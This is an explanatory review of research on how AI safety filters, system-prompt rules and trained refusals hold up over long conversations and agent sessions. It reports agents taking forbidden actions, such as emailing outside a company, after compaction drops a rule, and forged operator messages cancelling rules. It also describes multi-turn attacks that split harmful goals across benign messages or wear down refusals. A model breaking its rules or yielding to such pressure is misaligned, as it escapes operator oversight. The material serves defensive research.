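# How well AI safety filters hold up in long conversations

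## The safeguards around a chatbot and what it means for one to last

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a conversation. The ability that lets it explain vaccines or repair software would also let it help with a weapon or a break-in, so developers restrain it in two ways. During training, they teach the model to decline harmful requests. This tendency, called trained refusal, is part of the model itself. Once the model is in use, they add run-time safeguards around it. Some are rules in the text the model reads. Others are filters, which are classifiers that score a piece of text, or the model's internal activity, and can block it, flag it or send it elsewhere.

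Researchers have mostly tested language models on a single question and answer. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) criticises this practice because it hides how errors emerge over time. Real conversations can run to hundreds of turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A safeguard is durable if it protects as well late in such a conversation as it did at the start. Durability is hard to measure because several different things can make a safeguard appear to have weakened.

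### The path of a message

Before the user types anything, the model's context (all the text it can see when it writes its next reply) already contains the system prompt, which holds instructions from the company that operates the chatbot. Some of these instructions are safety rules. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, describes a policy on which risky actions, such as payments, the model must confirm with the user first. OpenAI puts this policy in the system prompt partly so that it can revise the policy quickly if a problem turns up. Such a rule can't check or block anything itself, so it works only as far as the model follows it. It stays at the start of the context as the conversation grows.

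An input filter can check a message before the model replies. Depending on the system, it may check only the newest message or everything so far. On Anthropic's Claude Fable models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Because an old request is still part of the conversation, it can set off the filter again many messages later.

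If the message passes, the model reads the whole context and either answers, answers in part, or declines. The strictness of this trained refusal can vary by account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model with a second, more conservative refusal boundary that the company switches on for accounts it considers risky. From outside, a trained refusal and a filter's block can look alike. Developers who connect their own software to Claude Fable 5 receive the same stop signal, "refusal", in both cases. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* points them to a separate field that identifies the classifier responsible, and a count of refusals that ignores this field combines the two safeguards.

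The output filter comes next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that reads only the reply, as the model writes it. At each token, the unit of text a model reads and writes (about three quarters of an English word), the filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a set level. But a reply can look harmless to a filter that doesn't have the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

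OpenAI stacks several filters at this point. For higher-risk uses, activation probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, check for signs that a harmful answer is coming. If they find any, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either resumes or blocks it. In all conversations, a fast classifier also flags messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which classifies the reply by threat type and blocks high-risk replies.

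When a filter fires, a system can block the content or respond in other ways. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark of filters for Southeast Asian languages, lists two gentler options: let the model answer with an extra warning in its system prompt, or rewrite the harmful part of the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method similar to the warning, in which the company can add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. In voice conversations, OpenAI's system can play a spoken safety message or end the call.

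Rerouting hands the conversation to another model, which may be less capable or more careful than the first. When Fable's filter blocks a biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this routing as per-message and temporary in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Per-message routing covers the next message only if the system detects signs of distress again, whereas a lasting switch covers it automatically.

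The last layer is review after the fact. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban the accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate. This layer has the widest scope, across conversations as well as within them, but it comes too late to block an answer the user has already read.

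### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter usually produces a score, and the system acts when that score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. The miss rate, or false negative rate in technical papers, is the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter reads 100,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones in a day.

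| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | Miss rate | Harmless messages flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 5% | 2,000 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 15% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 40% | 50 | 0.05% |

A higher threshold flags fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones. Harmful messages are so rare in this example that even the middle setting flags about six harmless messages for each harmful one it catches, so developers often set the false-alarm rate first. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their filters would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and that choice determined the miss rate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

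Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a developer needs a better classifier to reduce both. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including some that were very likely harmless. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data and retrained it to allow more of the harmless questions while still catching the dangerous ones. False alarms also matter less if a flag only sends the message to a second, more thorough filter, as in the system of Cunningham and colleagues, so the first filter can flag far more messages.

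Attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result. It usually describes the whole system, because an attempt has to get past every layer to succeed. Suppose the trained refusal alone would stop 80% of a set of attacks and the output filter alone would stop 90%. If the two fail independently, 2% of the attacks get through both, but if every attack that gets past the filter also defeats the refusal, 10% get through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make the two less likely to fail together.

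### Three things that look like erosion

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, supplies a useful quantity called the hazard: the chance of failure at a given turn when there has been none in any turn before. Li and colleagues apply it to conversations, though the failures they count are wrong answers under pressure from the user and not harmful ones. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the chance of getting through k turns without a failure is

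S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k)).

In the simplest case the hazard never changes. With the same value p at every turn, the product becomes (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing on each turn, and turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 turns, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. The safeguard is as good at turn 100 as at turn 1, but there have been more chances for it to fail. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts and to volume of use. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn attacks, a model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n, so scores tend to fall as n grows even though the model stays the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still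 give out dangerous information when deployed across billions of requests.

False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If turns were independent, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per turn would interrupt about 22% of harmless 50-turn conversations. A setting that looks mild on single messages can therefore be quite intrusive for someone who works with a chatbot all day.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If 1% of conversations fail at every turn and the other 99% never fail, the average is still 1% per turn, but only 1% of conversations contain a failure. At the other extreme, if no conversation fails twice, 50% of them fail once in 50 turns. Real conversations lie between these extremes, since earlier messages stay in the context and affect what comes next. The 39% is best read as a benchmark for the share of conversations that would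 contain a failure because of length alone, if the safeguard did not change and its errors were unrelated.

Erosion in the strict sense means that the hazard itself rises. Suppose it climbs steadily from 0.1% in the first turn to 1.9% in the fiftieth. The overall failure rate after 50 turns is within a tenth of a percentage point of the rate under a constant 1% hazard, so only the timing of failures distinguishes the two cases. With the constant hazard, about 10% of conversations fail in the first ten turns, and about 10% of those that reach turn 40 fail in the last ten. With the rising hazard, the figures are under 3% and about 16%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses similar curves to separate models whose failures come in an early spike from those with a flat or late-rising risk. The task was very different from safety filtering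 (at each of 20 steps, a model chose between a small reward now and a larger one later), but the same curve shapes apply to safety failures.

A turn-by-turn curve can show the average risk of failure falling even when no single conversation has become safer, because fragile conversations fail early and drop out of the count. For the same reason, a flat average may hide a rising risk within individual conversations.

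In the remaining case, each message is harmless by any reasonable standard, and a filter that reads messages one at a time correctly passes each of them, but the conversation as a whole is harmful. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes users who combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and even across accounts, into a harmful workflow. The company describes a similar pattern in conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the intent but the whole conversation can make it clear. The filter's miss rate in these cases, measured message by message, is zero. Lowering its threshold would mostly flag innocent people who ask the same ordinary questions.

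In this case, it helps to score the conversation as a whole or to carry information forward. OpenAI carries information forward in short safety summaries, because a later conversation may appear benign without the warning signs in an earlier one. Such context is not always available. OpenAI also runs a monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, but some requests from outside software reach it without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into one history.

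### Turns, tokens and the person typing

A conversation can be long in turns or in tokens. A hundred turns of 100 tokens each make 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 words, while a user who pastes in a 100,000-word novel sends over 130,000 tokens in a single turn. More turns create more chances for something to go wrong and more room to spread a request out. More tokens make a harmful passage a smaller part of what the filter reads, which weakens its effect on the verdict, a problem called dilution. Kramár and colleagues therefore test multi-turn conversations and long inputs as separate conditions. In everyday use, turns and tokens increase together, so a study that lengthens a conversation without controlling for either cannot show which one caused a decline in the filter's performance.

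How much each kind of length matters depends on what the filter reads. If a filter reads only the newest message, the length of the earlier conversation does not affect it, but it cannot detect harm spread over many messages. A filter that reads the whole conversation can in principle detect such harm, but the text it has to search grows with every message.

Who the user is matters as much as how long the conversation runs. An adversarial user rephrases after a refusal, starts again in a new conversation and keeps whatever worked, so his chance of success per attempt is not a fixed p. Developers most fear that such users will find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. The relevant measure is then how well the best known attack works and how much effort it took. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one response, letting the monitoring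 systems read more context for users the company considers high-risk.

For ordinary users, who are not looking for weaknesses in the filter, the right measures are average error rates on everyday messages, especially the rate of false alarms. A user in distress differs from both ordinary users and attackers. Someone who talks to a chatbot through a bad night is not trying to defeat a safeguard, so attack success rate has little meaning for that conversation. The danger signs may be faint and scattered over hours. A flat refusal can itself do harm, so a filter that detects the danger and simply blocks has not necessarily protected the user.

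## Rules written into the prompt during long working sessions

A safety rule in the system prompt works only as long as the model keeps following it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how long models keep following such instructions. The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user. The other was the model under test, with an instruction such as always to reply in French. After eight rounds, with one message from each side per round, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed question, and had the model answer again. A short program then scored each answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French.

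Across 200 such conversations, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 gradually stopped following its instruction and even began to follow its partner's. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also showed this behavior, usually called instruction drift. Both models are now far behind current ones, but later studies still rely on the explanation that Li and colleagues proposed.

### Attention decay

A chatbot writes one token at a time. For each new token, the model's attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A token with a higher weight has more effect on what comes next. If the system prompt takes up the first s tokens, its share of the attention when the model writes token t is

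π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, s),

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i. If all tokens had equal weight, this share would be about s/t. A 200-token prompt would get 20% of the attention after 1,000 tokens, 2% after 10,000 and 0.2% after 100,000.

Real models do not spread attention equally across the text. Li and colleagues tracked the prompt's share of attention in a smaller Llama 2 model and show the result for one of its many attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of weights. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their explanation, which they prove only for a simplified model, is that a model's own text stays close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the user's messages bring in unrelated material that competes with the prompt for attention.

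The researchers call attention decay a hypothesis, because falling attention and drift could occur together without one causing the other. They also tried to reverse the decay by raising the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinking the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This reduced drift, although stronger settings lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. The result supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since extra attention to the prompt might reduce drift even if something else caused it.

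### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests whether models stop following some kinds of rule sooner than others. The study covers 12 models from eight companies in 4,416 trials. In each trial, a model works as an agent, using tools to help a user find a fault in a web application. On turn 2 it reads a file with eight rules. Three require it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with a fixed tag and include an incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user keeps the investigation going with bland requests until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and then asks for a full written account of the incident. A program checks that account against each rule.

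The trials have three arms. One adds no text, and another adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third adds neutral descriptions of roughly the same length, to separate the effect of the added text's content from that of its length. Most combinations of model, arm and depth have 30 trials.

In the study's best-known result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 73% to 33% by turn 16 in the arm with no additions. That result covers only one of the eight rules, and the table shows how often the model complied with each.

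| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
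| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with the tag | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 97% | 100% |

The requirements held up, and so, more or less, did three of the five prohibitions. Gamage attributes the gap between the two kinds of rule partly to attention decay and partly to the examples each kind leaves in the conversation. A model that has opened ten replies with "STATUS:" has ten examples to copy in the eleventh. A reply without bullet points offers no such example, so the model has to override its habit each time. Once a bulleted list appears, later replies can copy that instead. The table suggests that the strength of the habit also matters, since accounts of technical incidents tend to include lists and code blocks, while "however" is easy to avoid.

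Other models behaved differently. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in 178 trials without the extra tools and broke a rule in only two of 185 trials with them. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required closing tag in more than half of its trials at every depth. Nemotron 120B got better at including the incident number, from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether any rule failed. In the arm with no additions, the share of trials with a broken rule rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and fluctuated between 3% and 33% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, so its failure rate could not rise.

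Some deployed systems do have formatting rules. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, tells the model to avoid bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asks for a list. But Gamage is interested in security, and uses formatting rules as a stand-in for bans on revealing passwords or forwarding customer data. Gamage acknowledges that it is untested whether those bans would decay at the same rate. A model's safety training may well reinforce a ban on leaking passwords, but it did not reinforce the formatting rules in the test.

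The way the rules reached the model also limits the result. Gamage presents the study as a test of instructions in the system prompt, but the system prompt in these trials only described the debugging job. The rules came from a file, so the model received them as one tool result among many. The findings therefore apply most directly to rules that an agent picks up while it works.

It is also unclear whether the number of tokens or the number of turns caused the failures. In an analysis of 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), while the turn number had no detectable effect (p = 0.78). Yet in the two models that received neutral padding, it produced only 38% of the effect of the tool descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. This may be because the trials with the most tokens were mostly those with the tool descriptions,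 so the token count partly reflected the effect of their content. Text about a related technical job may interfere with the rules more than filler does. Gamage didn't test padding on Mistral, Qwen, Nemotron or Gemma, the four models with results for each rule. In the trials with no added text, tokens and turns rose together, so Mistral's decline there doesn't distinguish between their effects.

### When compaction removes the rule

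Gamage's longest trials reached about 35,000 tokens, which these models can easily read at once. An agent that works for hours can accumulate more text than its model can read at once, so its software periodically summarizes or cuts older parts of the conversation. This process, called compaction, can delete a rule altogether. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often that leads an agent to break the rule. Early in each test session, the agent receives a rule, such as never to send email outside the company. It then does harmless work, and the software compacts the history. Next, the user asks the agent to do what the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent broke the rule, for example by inspecting the address on the email.

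When the seven models could see the full history, none broke a rule in any trial. After a single compaction, they broke one in 30% of trials. Rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%. When the models had never received a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of trials, so one compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

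There is good evidence that agents break the rule because compaction deletes it. Chen had a separate model judge whether the rule had survived in 405 compacted histories, some of them from tests with an attacker. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the histories that had lost it and in none of those that had kept it. Chen also edited the summaries directly, and GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when its summary left the rule out and in none when Chen put it back. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule throughout an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, which is evidence against length as the cause here, though that history is short compared with Gamage's.

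How reliably an agent follows its rules after compaction depends heavily on which model writes the summary. Chen tested this by having some models act on summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of trials with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM's.

The compaction method also made a large difference. The violation rate was 38% when the software cut the oldest messages, 36% with hierarchical summaries and 26% with an ordinary summary. A method that always keeps the oldest turn had no violations, but only because the rule was in that turn. It would not protect a rule given in the middle of a session. When Chen cut the summary allowance from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

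Long sessions go through compaction repeatedly, and in Chen's test the violation rate rose from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds. If the tasks and models were the same as in the main experiment, losing the rule can't explain the whole increase, because agents with no rule there had a violation rate of only 47%. One possible explanation is that this test used only company-specific rules, as several of Chen's follow-up tests do. Agents break those rules much more readily, so 78% may be close to the rate with no rule at all. Another possibility is that repeated summaries increasingly present the forbidden request as ordinary unfinished work. DeepSeek showed signs of this in the main experiment, where it took the forbidden action more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never been given a rule (37%).

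Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules the most. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for five such rules, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, but by only 6 points for four rules that overlap with ordinary safety training, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. When a summary drops a rule of the second kind, the model usually still refuses because of its training. Gamage's figures for bullet points may therefore overstate how quickly an agent would start to reveal secrets.

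Rules in the system prompt were unaffected, because the software in Chen's test excluded the system message from compaction, as some commercial frameworks do. The violation rate for the same rules was 50 percentage points higher when they came from a user's standing instruction, 45 points higher when they came from stored memory, and 33 points higher when they came from a tool's output. Chen found similar losses in widely used agent software. With the official summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 trials and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

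The remedy that Chen proposes is to pin the rules. The software copies them into a protected store, leaves that store out of compaction and inserts the exact text again after each summary. This takes about 47 tokens, and it brought violations down to 0% for every model and every compaction method. It did not make the agents overcautious. In a separate test they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules and 90% with the rules merely left in the history. (OpenAI's safety summaries apply a related idea to users at risk.)

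However, pinning works only for rules that the software can extract as a quotable sentence, which excludes unstated expectations. The model must also still judge which messages have the authority to change the rules. When a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the rules, violations rose to 17%. When the pinned rules were labeled as impossible to override from within the conversation, the rate fell to 10%. Chen concludes that a full solution must let operators change rules outside the text the model reads.

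### Remembering a rule and following it

One experiment found almost no loss. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename or an order never to reveal a secret key. Every later message from the user contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped after 142 turns, and so did the DeepSeek model after 200. When the user tried to change the codename, GPT-4o mentioned the original one and asked for clarification.

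This doesn't conflict with Chen's results, because Ma and Liu kept the original instructions in the context throughout. The contrast with Gamage is harder to explain, but the task probably accounts for much of it. GPT-4o often repeated the key facts word for word in its summaries, which put fresh copies near the end of the context. Like Gamage's requirements, the facts therefore had many recent examples for the model to copy. The models also had to recall information, whereas following a prohibition means holding back something they would normally do.

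Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, show that models can remember a rule without following it. They gave seven models one lasting rule each, such as a word limit, an output format or a role to play, and checked the models' answers at five points between turn 3 and turn 12. An answer counted as a success only if it kept the rule and also dealt properly with the user's latest request. After each failure, they asked the model to state the rule in a copy of the same conversation, and it could in 70 of 79 cases. A test like Ma and Liu's, which scores mainly what a model remembers, would miss most of these failures.

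The same study offers little evidence that rules generally wear off within a dozen turns. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures and dropped from 64% to 54%, but it was already doing badly at the start. In a longer test of the other six models, on rules about numbers, format and logic, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50 the models could still state all the numerical rules but followed them only 79% of the time. All five of those failures involved miscounting within the answer, which may reflect a weakness at counting more than a fading instruction.

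The experiments suggest that serious drift occurs mainly in certain models and with certain rules. Mistral's bullet points are an extreme case. None of the simulated users tried to talk the model out of its rules, which would test the prompt's instructions in a different way.

### Repeating the rules

If a rule weakens as the conversation moves away from it, the operator can state it again. This is called re-injection, and pinning is one form of it. Li and colleagues tried an early version in 2024, inserting the whole system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages. This reduced drift, most clearly late in the conversation, but the copies used up a lot of the context.

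Gamage recommends re-injecting a rule, or repeating it in the conversation, before the model reaches its "safe turn depth", the point where compliance falls below 50%. Mistral's compliance with a bullet-point rule was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point at turn 10.6, so the advice is to repeat the rule at least every ten turns. The experiment didn't test this, so the paper's statement that re-injection restores compliance is a prediction. A 50% threshold is also very low for a safety rule. Mistral broke this one in 27% of trials at turn 5, three turns after receiving it. Unless a repeated rule works better than the original did, a reminder every ten turns would leave a failure rate between a quarter and a half.

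Zhu and Yuan tested restating a rule after a model had broken it. This fully corrected 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 67% to 100% of the other models' failures, though those models had only a handful each. They also found that when a user had changed a rule but an automatic reminder still contained the old version, the models followed the old version in 74% of cases. This stopped entirely once the researchers updated the stored rule. A system that repeats instructions therefore needs a reliable way to record changes to them.

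Two further studies tested reminders over longer stretches, though for personas rather than safety rules. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming, in which people had worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The longest had 2,484 turns. The researchers copied each session at various points and asked the model a question unrelated to the work, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might answer that it has no preferences in a new chat but name Python after a long session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the standard assistant manner, and the researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

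In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. The change appeared early and did not grow as the session went on. Over all 57 sessions, with a newer Claude model, the average gap was only 0.165 points, and whether it was positive or negative depended on which of the five judge models did the scoring. These results are better evidence that some shift occurs than of how large it is.

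The reminder in this study is about 78 tokens long. It tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and includes a short example of answer formatting. In a test on ten sessions, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, close to the maximum, and the effect was still present 100 assistant messages later. Restating the session's original goal helped much less, and the effect wore off. These figures call for some caution because the reminder nearly gives the model the answers to the test questions. Placebo reminders with the same structure but irrelevant content, such as unit conversions, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

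The sessions also contained 169 compactions, which changed the drift by an average of only 0.03 points. This is compatible with Chen's result because the two studies measure different things. A summary could delete Chen's rules because they existed only in the conversation, but it can't remove the training that largely produces the assistant manner.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders and when to give them. Four language models played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, 14 from each side. Language models also served as judges, rating the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 at seven points in each conversation. With no reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student barely showed the condition.

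Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later part of this decline by 35–38%. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. The most effective method slowed it by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the ratings from the start of the conversation and write a few sentences on what to correct. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, which probably weakened all of them. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the ratings rose slightly in stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points in stretches without one.

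The timing of reminders mattered less than their content. Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point. Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage for the second approach, even though it usually produced more reminders. A likely reason is that it acts only after drift has happened. The 87% figure is hard to interpret because the corrective instructions differed from the other reminders in several ways, since they contained new information, suited the moment and came from another model. Still, the result favours correcting a specific lapse over repeating everything. Anthropic's mid-conversation additions to Claude's system prompt are targeted in a similar way.

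Anthropic has also used re-injection in a deployed product, with a more general long-conversation reminder for Claude. The reminder's effect is hard to study from outside because the published text is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Willison quotes Claude's own description of further instruction blocks that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. Someone testing Claude through the app therefore can't be sure from the published prompt which rules are in the model's context, or how recently a reminder repeated them.

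## Trained refusals under a user who persists for a hundred messages

A refusal learned in training comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay the same throughout a conversation. Unlike an instruction in the context, it has no text that an operator can repeat or compaction can delete. This makes it the natural standard for judging safeguards that developers add at run time. But training only makes a refusal likely given the text in the context, which keeps changing in a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how refusals hold up, with no filter attached, when a user pursues the same harmful goal for a hundred messages.

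### From the first reply to the fifty-first

The study covers three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion and Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion. Each received two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a doctor, such as doses, and one for dangerous information about building weapons. After the opening request, a second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable than the other. This copy was instructed to keep pursuing the original goal.

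Salmani and Lewis number each message in a conversation and call that number its depth. Depth 0 is the opening request, odd depths are the model's replies, and even depths are the user's follow-ups. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st, so the conversations lasted 6 and 51 turns.

In the first experiment, the researchers generated two versions of every message after the opening request, so each conversation branched into a tree. They built ten trees for each model and request, and each tree had 2¹¹ = 2,048 replies at depth 11. They scored every branch, but two versions per message are a tiny sample of what a model might write. Going much deeper was impractical because the number of messages doubles at each step. The second experiment therefore ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request to depth 101. Llama Guard 4, a guard model (a language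 model trained to label text as safe or unsafe), judged every reply.

The table shows the share of replies that it labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
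| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 points over the next 45. A six-turn test would have caught more than two thirds of the decline, and differences between models can already show by turn 4. The long conversations were still worth running, because every row got worse after the sixth reply.

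The starting figures are imprecise because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees give 20 first replies per row, so Gemma's 85% is 17 out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The 2,048 replies at the bottom of a tree are not independent either, because they all descend from the same two first replies. Still, the smallest drop by the sixth reply is 39 points, which is too large to attribute to chance in the first replies.

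### A falling share and a rising risk

It is tempting to read the table as a model's resistance wearing away. But the share of safe replies at a given depth is different from the hazard, the chance of a first failure at that point. It includes conversations that went wrong long before. Suppose that a safe reply has a fixed chance a of being followed by an unsafe one, and an unsafe reply has a fixed chance b of being followed by a safe one. If s(n) is the share of safe replies at reply n, then

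s(n + 1) = (1 − a) × s(n) + b × (1 − s(n)).

With a = 15%, b = 7% and a starting share of 96%, the share falls to 50% by the sixth reply and 32% by the 51st, close to the table's averages of 49% and just over 30%. So a model whose resistance never changes could produce nearly the same figures, as long as conversations that go wrong usually stay wrong.

With fixed chances, the curve would be almost flat by the sixteenth reply, but Salmani and Lewis describe a decline that continues through the long conversations, with a further drop near the end in the case where they plot both speakers. This suggests some real erosion on top of the early losses. Measuring it would require knowing how often conversations fail for the first time at each reply and how often they recover, and the researchers recommend that future tests measure both.

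### Why the latest message may not be the whole explanation

Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard 4 label the simulated user's messages as well, to check whether the user had just become better at asking. Many of the early messages were unsafe. The share of safe messages generally rose later, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, but the assistant's share of safe replies kept falling. If a model reacted only to the newest message, milder messages should have led to safer replies.

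The researchers conclude that the earlier conversation probably matters. The old requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context and may lead the model to continue in the same direction. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because a message that Llama Guard classifies as safe can still serve a harmful goal. For example, a user may ask a bland follow-up question to get the missing half of an answer.

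The milder messages could also be a result of the unsafe replies, since the user has less reason to press once the assistant has started to help. The copy playing the user may also have drifted away from its instructions, as the chatbots of Li, Liu and colleagues did. A safety-trained model told to play a persistent wrongdoer could well drift back towards politeness. Neither explanation supports the idea that only the latest message counts, because a follow-up question gets its harmful meaning from the history. But both make the mildness of the user's messages a poor measure of how much pressure the assistant was under.

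### One judge and no harmless conversations

Every result in the table depends on Llama Guard 4's labels, but Salmani and Lewis do not specify what text the guard model received. If it received each reply alone, it could have passed harmful replies that look innocent without the question, and the real decline may be worse than the reported one. If it received the whole conversation, fifty messages of harmful requests could have led it to label harmless replies unsafe, and these errors would then account for some of the reported decline. Guard models can also become less accurate as their input grows, which would distort the later figures in a way that is hard to predict.

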